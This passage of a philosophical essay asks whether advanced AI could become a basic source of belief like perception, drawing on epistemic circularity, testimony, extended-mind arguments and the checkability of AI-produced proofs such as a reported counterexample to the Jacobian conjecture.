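# Whether advanced AI could become a basic source of belief

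## Basic sources of belief and the circle in defending them

People form beliefs in a fairly small number of ways. They look and listen, remember, notice what they themselves are feeling, reason, and take other people's word for things. Philosophers who study knowledge call these sources of belief, and they have long known that nobody seems able to show that eyesight or memory is trustworthy without trusting eyesight or memory in the process. People trust them anyway, and most philosophers think they are right to do so.

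Artificial intelligence (AI) may be turning into another basic source of belief. People already ask AI systems about medicine, law and mathematics and believe the answers. They could still check many of those answers in other ways. But AI systems may eventually produce answers that human observation, memory and reasoning cannot check, and people could then check them only by consulting more AI. Whether trust in AI would then deserve the same standing as trust in the senses depends partly on what standing trust in the senses has, which is less obvious than it seems.

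### What a source of belief is

The modern discussion goes back to *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), by the American philosopher William Alston. He took his problem from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who had asked whether people are rational to trust perception, introspection, memory, testimony and reasoning. Alston described each of these as a habit of responding to a certain kind of input with a certain kind of belief. The input may be an experience. If it looks to someone as though there is a tree ahead, she comes to believe that there is one, unless she has strong reason not to. The input may also be another belief, as when she draws a conclusion from something she already believes.

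Habits of this kind come in any width. Sense perception as a whole is one, and so is believing that there is a typewriter on the desk whenever it looks as though there is. Alston thought his argument ran the same way for both. (With AI the choice of width is less innocent, since "AI" and "this version of this program, on questions about chemistry" could differ a great deal in how often they are right.)

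A source is reliable, in Alston's sense, if it tends to yield true beliefs in the sorts of situations in which people normally use it. A run of past successes is evidence of this tendency, not the tendency itself. A reliable source can still fail in other situations. Eyesight would fail in a world where a demon fed everyone illusions, but that does not make it less reliable in ordinary places such as kitchens and roads.

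### Checking perception by perception

Suppose a woman looks out her kitchen window and comes to believe that there is a goldfinch outside. The obvious way to check is to go and look, but that uses sense perception to check sense perception. Alston considered ways around this. A camera could photograph the garden and a second instrument could read the photograph, but somebody would still have to read the second instrument. He even imagined a science of ecology so exact that people could infer the goldfinch's presence, much as astronomers inferred Neptune's position before anyone had seen it. That science would still rest on observations, and so would the particular facts about the garden needed for the inference.

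Less direct arguments for the reliability of perception also depend on perception. One is that perception lets people predict and control events, which would be strange if it were mostly wrong, but people check their predictions by looking. Another is that independent observers usually agree about what is in front of them, but each learns what the others report by listening. Alston also considered an argument, taken from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that without reliable senses people would have no common language in which to raise the question. He replied that nobody can know by reasoning alone that people acquire language only through their senses, because reasoning alone can't rule out that they are born with one.

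From cases like these, Alston defined a source of belief as *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability will use premises drawn from that same source. He thought it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning are basic too. He did not claim to have proved this even for perception, and he left open that an argument from pure reason, like the one Descartes attempted, might succeed. Because philosophers also use "basic" in other senses, it helps to call a source *unvindicable* if nobody can give a good argument for its reliability without using premises drawn from it.

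The simplest argument for the reliability of perception is a track-record argument, which reasons from a source's past successes to its general reliability. Adapted from Alston's version, it runs:

1. On Monday morning Ann believed, from looking, that there was a goldfinch outside the window, and there was a goldfinch outside the window.
2. On Monday afternoon Ann believed, from looking, that the kettle was on the stove, and the kettle was on the stove.
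3. Likewise for a large and carefully chosen sample of such beliefs, of which 97% were true.
4. Therefore, sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

The inductive reasoning in this argument is fine. The problem is in the second half of each line, because someone had to look to find out that there was a goldfinch and that the kettle was on the stove.

### Why this is not just assuming the conclusion

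The crudest kind of circular argument uses its conclusion as a premise, as in "perception is reliable, therefore perception is reliable." Alston called this logical circularity. Such an argument is valid but establishes nothing, because anyone entitled to the premise is already entitled to the conclusion.

Ann's track record is different because the sentence "sense perception is reliable" does not appear before line 4, and a person could accept every earlier line without having thought about reliability in general. But she relies on perception in practice when she accepts that there was a goldfinch. If someone kept challenging that premise, she would eventually have to appeal to the reliability of her senses. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*, which occurs when an argument for a source's reliability takes at least one premise from that source.

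The circle comes mainly from the situation of the person arguing rather than the wording of the argument. Creatures that could detect goldfinches without using their senses could give Ann's argument, word for word, without any circle. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva 2016) builds this into its definition, on which an argument is epistemically circular *for a particular thinker*. This will matter for AI, because a chemist with a laboratory may be able to test an AI's answer about a molecule in ways her neighbour cannot.

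Alston held that an epistemically circular argument can still give someone good reason to believe its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing that something is the way it looks to her whenever she has no overriding reason for doubt, even if she has not first established that her eyes are reliable. She can then use such beliefs as premises in an inductive argument that her eyes are reliable. Since the premises are justified and induction is legitimate, the conclusion can be justified too. Alston argued that requiring her to justify trusting her eyes first would start a regress. If a visual experience is not enough without a justified belief that such experiences are reliable, why would the experience plus that belief be enough without a further justified belief that the combination is reliable? Some condition has to suffice simply by holding, and he saw no reason why the visual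 experience, without overriding reasons for doubt, could not be that condition.

The argument cannot persuade someone who doubts her senses in practice as well as in conversation, because she has no reason to accept the premise that there was a goldfinch. Alston thought it could still help a person who goes on trusting her senses while wondering whether that is rational.

Alston later grew less comfortable with this defence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his 1993 book, *The Reliability of Sense Perception*, in which he conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could use the same defence. If gazing is reliable, its record, as judged by more gazing, will show that it is. He wrote that offering this argument to someone who wants to know which sources to trust is offering "a stone instead of bread". Lynch and Silva develop the point with an invented character,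 Sally, who takes every perceptual experience as a sign that she is living in a computer simulation. When she sees a lake, she believes that there is no lake but acts as though there were one, so she gets by. Sally can compile a track record for her way of forming beliefs as easily as anyone else can for the normal way, and neither side can give the other a reason it must accept. So even if Alston is right that such arguments can provide justification, they can't show which of two rival sources to trust.

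### The fuel gauge and the model that marks its own answers

The worry is clearer with a simpler instrument. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads, although she has no evidence that it works. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* retells the case, she looks at the gauge and believes both that it reads "Full" and that the tank is full. She infers that the gauge was accurate this time. After doing the same on many other days, she concludes that the gauge is generally reliable, though she has never looked in the tank. Vogel called this *bootstrapping* and used it as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Because the gauge does in fact work, every step Roxanne takes is reliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that her conclusion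 is justified.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects not just reliabilism but every theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. Alston's theory is one of these. In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, Cohen (2010) gives an example about eyesight. A man who has no idea whether his colour vision works has a friend hold up coloured cards. The first looks red, so he believes that it is red and concludes that his colour vision worked. He does the same with every other card. He could have predicted the perfect score before seeing any of the cards, and he would have got the same score even if red things always looked green to him.

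Language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, make this sort of test very easy to run. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using probabilities that it computes from the text so far. To build one, a company takes a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and runs it over an enormous amount of text, adjusting the parameters to make the network better at predicting what comes next. The company then trains it further on sample answers graded by people, other models or automatic checks, which makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed while the public uses the model. Months later the company releases a new version with different parameters, and in time it withdraws the old one, often keeping much the same product name. A track record therefore applies only to the version that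 produced it, and whether the next version deserves the same trust has to be considered separately.

Suppose a user who knows no chemistry asks a model 100 chemistry questions and accepts each answer. She then asks the same model whether each answer was right, gets "yes" 100 times, and concludes that the model scores 100%.

She has made two mistakes that Barnett (2013) distinguishes in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* Accepting the answers and counting them as successes is Roxanne's bootstrapping. Asking the model for a verdict on itself is what Barnett calls self-verification. His example is a traveller on an island of truth-tellers, liars and fools who tries to find out whether a stranger is a truth-teller by asking him. Reid had made much the same point about asking a man whether he is honest.

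Suppose that 30 of the answers are false because training left some stable errors in the parameters, and that the same errors shape the verdicts. The model still scores 100%, as it would have if every answer had been true. Because a perfect score was certain either way, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the score gives her no reason to move from one hypothesis towards the other.

The test can still detect some errors, though. Suppose the model errs at random on one question in ten, and errs just as often, and independently, when it judges its answers. It will then give a verdict of "right" when the answer and the judgement are both correct (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both mistaken (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so about 18 of the 100 verdicts would be "wrong", and the user would notice. If all 100 verdicts are "right", that is decent evidence against scattered, independent errors, but no evidence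 against an error that the model repeats whenever anyone asks. Cohen similarly grants that colours that kept shifting would have alerted the man with the cards, but a steady swap of red and green would not.

Philosophers disagree about which step is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Michael Titelbaum, among others, with the proposal that the mistake is relying on a "no-lose investigation", one that could never have counted against the hypothesis it was supposed to test. That describes the user's case fairly well, at least when the errors are stable. Barnett defends the view that the mistake comes earlier, and that Roxanne should not have believed the gauge about the tank in the first place, because nobody may trust a source without prior reason to think it reliable.

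Barnett's rule that people need a prior reason to trust a source is attractive for gauges and chatbots but alarming for eyesight. Finding out whether human eyes are reliable seems to require investigation, and investigation uses the eyes. Cohen opens his paper with this problem, which would leave nobody with any justified perceptual beliefs. Some philosophers avoid it by holding that people have reason to trust perception before any investigation, or a default entitlement to trust it without evidence. Others accept that knowledge of reliability is easier to get than it seems it should be. Either way, it is surprisingly hard to write a rule that counts the chatbot user's trust as unjustified without doing the same to ordinary trust in eyesight.

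Roxanne can check her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank or driving until the car stops, and the chatbot user can open a textbook or ask a chemist. People have no independent way to check perception as a whole, but on Alston's account they may trust it anyway. They would also have no independent way to check an AI system whose answers went beyond every human check, but that alone would hardly make the system comparable to perception. A crystal gazer who only ever described the afterlife would be impossible to check too, and nobody would count that in her favour. Would such an AI system be like perception, a source that people cannot vindicate but may reasonably trust, or like the chatbot that marked its own 100 answers?

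## Four meanings of "basic"

Philosophers who call perception basic may mean any of at least four things: that it works without help from other sources, that nobody can defend it without using it, that people are entitled to trust it before they have evidence for it, or that people could not manage without it. Perception plausibly has all four properties, so it is easy to assume that a source with one of them has the others. But some sources have only some of these properties. Even if people one day cannot check what AI systems produce, for example, it does not follow that they will be entitled to trust those systems.

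### The four properties

A source of belief is *structurally independent* if it can give someone a justified belief without another source operating at the same time. A man who looks up and sees the moon needs only his eyes to be justified in believing that it has risen. Another source could still take that justification away. *O lugar do testemunho na estrutura do conhecimento e da justificação* (Audi 2017), the Portuguese translation of a paper that the American philosopher Robert Audi published in English in 1997, gives the example of someone who sees the moon but withholds judgement because he firmly believes he is hallucinating it. Audi distinguishes this negative dependence from positive dependence, where another source has to contribute something. Only positive dependence counts against structural independence.

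Memory passes this test as a source of justification, though not of knowledge. Seeming to remember that a museum is on 53rd Street can justify someone in believing it now, even if no other source supports the belief. But nobody can know it from memory without having first learned it another way, so Audi holds that memory preserves knowledge and does not produce it.

Alston used "basic" to mean *unvindicable*. The list of sources he took from Reid included testimony (other people's word), but he left it out, without saying why, when he named the sources that are plausibly basic in this sense.

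People have a *default entitlement* to a source if they may rely on it without first having evidence that it is reliable. They can lose this entitlement, for instance by learning that the source has often been wrong lately. Some philosophers, such as Tyler Burge, extend it to testimony. People can have this entitlement even when they could check what the source says. If a stranger with an ordinary-looking watch says it is nine o'clock, Audi thinks a hearer can come to know the time without any evidence about the stranger, provided that the stranger knows it and the hearer has no reason for doubt. The hearer could also check the station clock instead of relying on the stranger.

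Finally, a source is *indispensable* if people need it to succeed in a project that reason requires them to pursue. Making sense of one's surroundings may be such a project. David Enoch and Joshua Schechter use this idea of indispensability to defend basic ways of reasoning. It is stricter than the everyday sense in which people call their phones indispensable.

### Thermometers and crystal balls

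A thermometer has none of these four properties, yet it is a good way to find out the temperature. Someone has to look at it, so it is not structurally independent. Its maker can vindicate it by checking that it reads 0 degrees Celsius in melting ice and 100 in boiling water at sea level. Vindication requires only that she take no premise from the thermometer she is testing, so she can use her eyes and some physics. A buyer who trusts it without testing it usually has evidence too, because she has found other thermometers accurate. And people managed without thermometers until the seventeenth century.

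If someone uses a crystal ball to forecast rain, anyone can vindicate or discredit it by waiting a day to see whether it rains. If they use it only to describe the afterlife, it is unvindicable, but trivially so. Alston's definition requires that every otherwise good argument for a source's reliability use premises from that source, and a source with no otherwise good arguments for its reliability meets that requirement automatically. The definition therefore covers both perception, which people cannot check from outside because nearly all their checking relies on it, and sources that no evidence bears on either way. A prediction that AI answers will one day be "uncheckable" could describe either situation.

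Alston eventually suggested a difference between perception and crystal gazing. *Is Epistemic Circularity Vicious?*, which rejects his defence of circular arguments, reports his later view that perception shows "significant self-support". By using their senses, people have learned how eyes and ears work, which helps them explain when and why the senses can be trusted. We can't assume that crystal gazing supports itself in the same way.

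That has some force against crystal balls, but less against AI. Self-support is evidence of reliability only if an unreliable source would struggle to produce it. A language model can produce pages of detailed, consistent explanation of how it works and where it tends to go wrong, whether or not the explanation is accurate.

### Audi on testimony

Testimony is the familiar source that most resembles AI, since both supply ready-made claims in words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes it as clearly indispensable, but treats it as an open question whether testimony is basic or reduces to some combination of perception, memory and inference. Audi's answer is that testimony is essential but not basic. He suspects that no normal human being would know anything without it, because people need one another in order to learn a language. (He makes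 an exception for a human being whom somebody creates artificially as a fully formed adult.)

Audi begins by granting that people usually take each other's word without any reasoning. If a healthy-looking friend mentioned recently walking thirty miles, Audi would believe it, though he would not believe someone who claimed to have climbed Everest without ropes. On his account, a hearer's other beliefs act as a filter that lets claims through unless something triggers it. The hearer believes a claim that gets through directly, without inferring it from her friend's honesty, and Audi doubts that she even needs to believe that her friend said it. He is willing to call the resulting belief basic, in the modest sense that it is not based on other beliefs.

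But a basic belief can come from a source that isn't basic. To believe something on a friend's word, the hearer has to hear it, read it or perceive it in some other way, while perception doesn't depend on another source like this. Audi calls testimony's dependence on perception *operational*, to distinguish it from the way a conclusion depends on its premises. The hearer has to perceive the words, but she need not form any beliefs about them.

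Audi also argues that testimony passes knowledge on without creating it. If he guesses correctly that a lecturer lost his temper and tells someone who believes him, she still doesn't know it, because he didn't know it himself. A chain of testimony must therefore start with someone who found out in another way. The people in the chain can still know more together than any of them found out alone. In an example Audi borrows from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, mapmakers each survey one part of a territory, so each of them knows its overall shape largely from the others.

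Justification is different again. A speaker with no justification for a claim can still give his hearer some, if she has good reason to think him honest and well informed. But according to Audi, she cannot get all of that reason from further testimony. If Jane vouches for Bert, for example, that doesn't help a hearer who has no reason to trust Jane.

### Reading what an AI produces

The point about perception applies equally to AI. People have to read or hear a model's answer to learn anything from it. As long as that is true, AI is not structurally independent, however reliable it becomes. The point about Jane and Bert also applies to a user who asks one model whether she can trust another.

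The claim that testimony only passes knowledge on is harder to apply. Suppose a model correctly predicts the shape of a molecule that nobody has measured. No person knew the shape beforehand, and it is doubtful whether the model knows anything. If it doesn't, Audi's rule implies that the user cannot come to know the shape from the model's testimony. Yet people learn the temperature from a thermometer, which doesn't know it.

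So perhaps an AI's answer is more like an instrument reading than a person's report. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) describes the difference, following Miranda Fricker and Edward Craig. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated, while with an informant they also consider whether she is sincere and well placed to know. The paper treats AI answers as testimony because of how people deal with them in practice, and leaves aside what AI fundamentally is. By contrast, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis from May 2026, observes that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. Audi's own rough definition requires only an *apparent* attempt to convey information, and a chatbot's answer would seem to qualify.

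Whether we classify AI as an instrument or a speaker affects what a vindication of it would have to cover. Comparing an instrument with known cases may be enough, but trusting a speaker also raises questions about honesty. The classification makes no difference to structural independence, because people have to look at thermometers just as they have to look at letters.

Audi's discussion also shows that a source can be vindicable in small pieces and unvindicable as a whole. David Hume held that people trust reports because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. For a single report this can work. A listener who hears on the news that there has been an earthquake in Indonesia can consider the programme's record and what he remembers about the region's geology. But he learned most of that geology from other people, and probably much of the programme's record too. Audi concludes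 that if someone set aside everything he had ever accepted on another's word, he could not build a justification for testimony in general out of what was left. (Audi does not think anyone needs to.)

AI could end up in the same position well before its answers go beyond what people can check. If textbooks, reference works and expert opinions come to depend on AI, a user may still be able to look up any one answer but have fewer and fewer sources independent of AI to check it against.

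### Removing the screen

One possible reply to Audi's argument is that people have to read or listen to an AI's answers only because of present technology. If the answers arrived directly in a person's mind, the argument would apparently no longer apply. In one version of this reply, the mind already extends beyond the head, and in the other, engineers put the AI inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, defend the more surprising version. They start from Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape by ninety degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players also use the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, most people would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers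 see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

They then extend the argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

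Otto has to use his eyes to read his notebook. Clark and Chalmers don't think this matters, as long as he can reliably get the information when he needs it. They may be right about where his belief is stored, but Audi asked what has to operate for a person to gain a justified belief. In a dark room, Inga can still recall the address, but Otto can't read his notebook. Counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind also doesn't make its contents trustworthy. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and his belief is false even if the notebook is part of his mind.

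Language models fit the example badly in any case. As *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes them, Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook:

- he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant
- he can get at the information without difficulty
- he automatically endorses what he finds there
- he endorsed the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there

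Someone who asks a model a new question has never endorsed the answer before, so the last condition fails. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically endorse a model's output, and that a well-used model is therefore "consulted, not extended". A careless user could meet the automatic endorsement condition, but only through what the paper identifies as the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. The paper acknowledges that Clark, writing with Smart and others in 2025, sees more of a resemblance in systems that retrieve stored documents and use them to compose an answer. That seems fair when the documents are the user's own notes, which is close to Otto's situation, but less convincing for an answer about a molecule the user had never heard of.

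The engineering version does better on Audi's question. Michael Lynch, who co-wrote the paper about Sally, calls the technology *neuromedia*, meaning roughly a device that has the functions of a smartphone, fits among a person's brain cells and responds to her thoughts. *Neuromedia, extended knowledge and understanding* (Lynch 2014) discusses it in connection with extended knowledge, and *Neuromedia, cognitive offloading, and intellectual perseverance* (Turner 2022) treats it as a near-future brain–computer interface. *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education* presents it as an especially persuasive case of extended cognition. A person with such a device who wondered what the boiling point of ethanol is would find that she knew, without looking at anything.

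Audi replies in a footnote that, for his purposes, telepathy and other strange ways of receiving testimony can count as perception. A brain link would presumably count too. This protects his thesis, but if every channel by which a message could arrive is perception by definition, the claim that testimony depends on perception is not very informative. It seems better to concede that an AI linked to the brain might be structurally independent, and to ask how much that independence would matter.

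### Truetemp and Norman

Keith Lehrer described such a person in 1990, in a case that Nagel (2012) quotes in full in *Knowledge and Reliability*. During brain surgery, an experimental surgeon gives a man called Mr Truetemp a tiny device that combines a very accurate thermometer with a computer that can produce thoughts. Truetemp has no idea that the device is there. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts without reflection and never checks a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees.

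Laurence BonJour had already made the same point with a clairvoyant called Norman. *Belief Ownership without Authorship* summarises the 1985 version, in which Norman's power is completely reliable on certain subjects, but he has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. The power leads him to believe that the president is in New York City. BonJour thought it "epistemically irrational and irresponsible" for Norman to accept this. In a later version, he added that the clairvoyant cannot tell such a belief apart from a stray hunch.

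Norman's clairvoyance is structurally independent because it doesn't depend on his eyes or ears. Anyone could vindicate it by comparing his beliefs with the president's diary, and Norman could do without his clairvoyance. If BonJour is right, a source can be both structurally independent and reliable while its owner has no entitlement to trust it. The same could be true of an AI wired into the brain.

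Lehrer and BonJour, like Vogel with his fuel gauge, meant their cases as objections to reliabilism. Alvin Goldman, its best-known defender, shared the intuition that Truetemp lacks knowledge but did not think it was strong evidence against the theory. He thought people judge such cases by comparing them with familiar examples of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, such as clear vision and wishful thinking. Truetemp's beliefs come with no sensory experience, so they match none of the good examples, and people deny that he has knowledge even though, in Goldman's view, reliability is what really matters. Nagel finds this explanation incomplete because a process that resembles neither the good examples nor the bad ones should leave people without a verdict, yet many feel quite sure that Truetemp does not know.

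Nagel herself argues that Truetemp's beliefs are not reliably formed. The device makes a thought about the temperature occur to him, but he doesn't believe the thought until he accepts it, and a person who unreflectively accepts whatever odd thoughts enter his head would have accepted false ones just as readily. A long run of true beliefs doesn't change this. One could object that in Lehrer's story the device also causes the acceptance, and might do so only for its own accurate thoughts. Nagel grants that people can, with some effort, read the case this way, but she argues that their intuitions about it are then weak evidence, because people are bad at imagining belief without self-consciousness.

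Other philosophers locate the problem in what Truetemp believes about himself. *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample* (exapologist, 2010) quotes Plantinga's reply that Truetemp has a defeater, a reason that removes or weakens the justification his belief would otherwise have. Truetemp thinks he is built like other people, and he knows that they cannot sense the exact temperature. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) judges several reliabilist replies unsuccessful and also appeals to defeaters, specifically those that bear on how a belief was formed. Beebe, in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, argues that Lehrer left out too much and that readers fill the gaps with mistaken assumptions. He compares Truetemp with real people who have received new perceptual faculties.

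A customer who buys a brain link is in a better position than Truetemp because she knows the device is there. She has no reason to think her thoughts about ethanol lack a source, so Plantinga's defeater doesn't apply. She may also have read test results and checked some of the answers against a reference book. But then her trust rests on that evidence, much as it would with a thermometer, and the link only saves her from having to look at a screen. If she had none of this evidence and didn't know the device existed, she would be in the same position as Truetemp.

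The harder case is someone who has had a link since infancy, in a society where everyone has one. She has no evidence that it is reliable when she starts using it, but babies have no such evidence for their eyes either. If the link is reliable, a reliabilist can count her beliefs as justified, and an opponent has to explain why babies are justified in trusting their eyes when she isn't justified in trusting the link. This seems to be the best case for an AI that matches perception. Nagel's point about unreflective acceptance still raises a problem, because if she accepts whatever the link supplies, her beliefs are only as reliable as the link, and each new version of the software could change its reliability.

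A direct link could also make trust harder to withdraw. Clark and Chalmers quote a science-fiction novel by Maureen McHugh in which the narrator, Zhang, connects to a computer system, wonders what time it is, and finds 10:52 in his mind. He used to be able to distinguish what he knew from what the system told him, but now he can't. Suppose he learns that the system has been wrong about chemistry for a month. He has good reason to give up the chemistry beliefs it gave him in that time, but he doesn't know which ones they are. A person who reads answers on a screen can at least remember where she got them.

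### The sources compared

The table applies the four properties to the sources discussed so far. "Open" marks questions about AI that need further evidence.

| Source | Structurally independent? | Unvindicable? | Default entitlement? | Indispensable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Yes | Plausibly | Yes, on many accounts | Yes |
| Memory | Yes, though it preserves what people learned in other ways | Plausibly | Yes, on many accounts | Yes |
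| Testimony | No, because people must perceive it | Single reports no; testimony as a whole plausibly | Disputed | Plausibly |
| Thermometer | No | No | No; people have evidence for it | No |
| Crystal ball | No, because someone must look into it | Only if nothing else bears on its pronouncements | No | No |
| AI | No, while people must read or hear its output; disputed for a brain link | No for answers people can check without AI; open for the rest | Open | Open |

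## Which AI outputs people can still check

Whether AI is unvindicable depends on how much of its output people can check without it. Many researchers expect that share to shrink. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants new ways to measure AI systems, partly because it expects people to use these systems for high-stakes tasks where "humans will be unable to evaluate them".

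So far, how hard an AI's answer is to check seems to depend more on the kind of question than on how clever the answer is. The most impressive things AI systems produced in 2026 were mathematical proofs, which people can check more thoroughly than almost anything else an AI has written. People have far more trouble checking more modest work, such as a short plan for a research project.

### Unchecked and uncheckable

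Most AI output goes unchecked, even though people could check it. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to summarise a contract, then sign the contract without reading it. Trusting the summary may be unwise, but they could have checked it by reading the contract or paying a solicitor to read it.

Other outputs are too large for any one person to check. In November 2026 a mathematician released an AI-written proof that runs to 17 million lines of code. A person reading one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 24 years to finish it. But a group can divide up the checking, as Plantinga's mapmakers divided up their territory, or have a machine do the tedious part.

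An AI output is *checkable* if people can establish that it is correct without relying on an AI's judgement, even if no one has done so. They can use ordinary tools such as microscopes, calculators and conventional computer programs, because people can establish that these are reliable without asking an AI. The comparison with perception needs output that no group of people could check in this way.

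People often confuse this with epistemic opacity, an idea the philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced in 2004 and defined more carefully in a 2009 paper on computer simulation. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque to her if a creature like her could never know all of it. Humphreys was thinking of simulations in which a computer takes far more steps than anyone could follow.

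Language models are opaque in this sense even to the engineers who build them. The engineers can look up any parameter, but they can't say what most parameters contribute to a particular answer. Whether models are essentially opaque is less clear, since researchers may get better at working this out. But people can still check some answers that come from an opaque process. If a model finds the two prime factors of a 40-digit number, anyone can multiply them together to check the answer without knowing how the model found it. A transparent process can also produce an answer that nobody alive today can check, such as a projection of the world's population in 2300 made on a pocket calculator with a fixed growth rate.

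### Four ways to check one answer

The most obvious way to check an answer is to do the work again, as when a bookkeeper adds up a column a second time. This works for almost any kind of question, but it takes about as long as the original work and needs someone at least as good at it. It is therefore probably the first check people will lose as AI improves.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm, such as the prime factors of a large number. The person checking such an answer can be much less capable than the person or AI that found it.

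A person can also run a mechanical checker, a conventional program that applies fixed rules to an AI's answer. She has to trust the program, but her reasons for trusting it don't have to involve AI.

A person can also check a prediction against the outcome. If a model forecasts rain for tomorrow, she can look out of the window tomorrow, and if it predicts the shape of a molecule, a chemist can measure the molecule. She can use either check without understanding meteorology or chemistry, but the outcome has to arrive in time to be useful.

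Each of these checks applies to a single answer. We need a separate argument to decide whether a model's success on answers people have checked is a reason to believe its other answers.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians met a version of the problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. They showed that the smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of regions. A computer then checked each arrangement and found that none could occur in a smallest counterexample. The computer's part took more than a thousand hours, and nobody has worked through it by hand.

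The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result meant changing what counts as a proof. He thought that proofs had always been *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician could look over the whole of one and see that it worked. Nobody had surveyed this one. Mathematicians believed the missing part because a machine had run a certain program and reported success, and Tymoczko regarded that as a kind of experiment. He concluded that they knew the theorem partly from experience. (Tyler Burge later disputed that conclusion.)

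Tymoczko illustrated the worry with a story about a Martian mathematician called Simon. Simon is far better than his colleagues, who at first check his proofs and find them correct. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and assures the others that he has checked them himself. Eventually the Martians accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had much the same form.

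The story of Simon and the Martians fits a language model better than it fits Appel and Haken's computer. The Martians had only Simon's assurance and his past successes to rely on. Appel and Haken's program followed instructions that other people could read, and other mathematicians later wrote new programs for a simpler version of the proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version that a general-purpose proof checker could verify from the axioms up.

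### A counterexample anyone can test

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture, which is old and well known, was false. He had found a counterexample using the company's model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* took its title from his post.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or squashes space near a given point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are very close together always go to different places. According to the conjecture, points that are far apart then go to different places too, so the whole map can be run backwards.

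Fable's map takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and returns these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

If *x* and *y* are 0 and *z* is −1/4, the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). If *x* is 1, *y* is −3/2 and *z* is 13/2, then xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first number in the result is then −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8, which is 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also 0. Two different starting points give the same result, so the map cannot be reversed from there. The remaining step is to check that the determinant is never zero. It is −2 everywhere, which a student who can differentiate polynomials can confirm with some patience.

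Finding the map was harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called the verification extremely quick but wrote that the example looks like a "massive miracle". More than a thousand coefficients of the determinant could have been non-zero, and all of them cancel. He thought a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map. The arithmetic above would be just as good if the model had found the map by luck or had a completely wrong theory of why it works. Anyone who distrusts human arithmetic can also consult *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), in which Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle. They date their check 20 July, the day of the announcement.

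Mathematicians soon understood the example too. Tao's explanation starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, so it can arise in three ways, depending on which factor counts as the linear one. The resulting map therefore sends three different starting points to the same place. With a suitable restriction, it also sends nearby points to different places. The hard part is to show that the space of starting points is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can show this by calculation but admits that he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. That step still looks like luck, but people can now follow the whole argument. Tao discloses in his post that he used an AI chatbot to confirm several calculations. He could presumably have done them by hand, which is enough to make the argument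 checkable by people, but in practice people may already rely on AI for their checks more than they need to.

### Seventeen million lines

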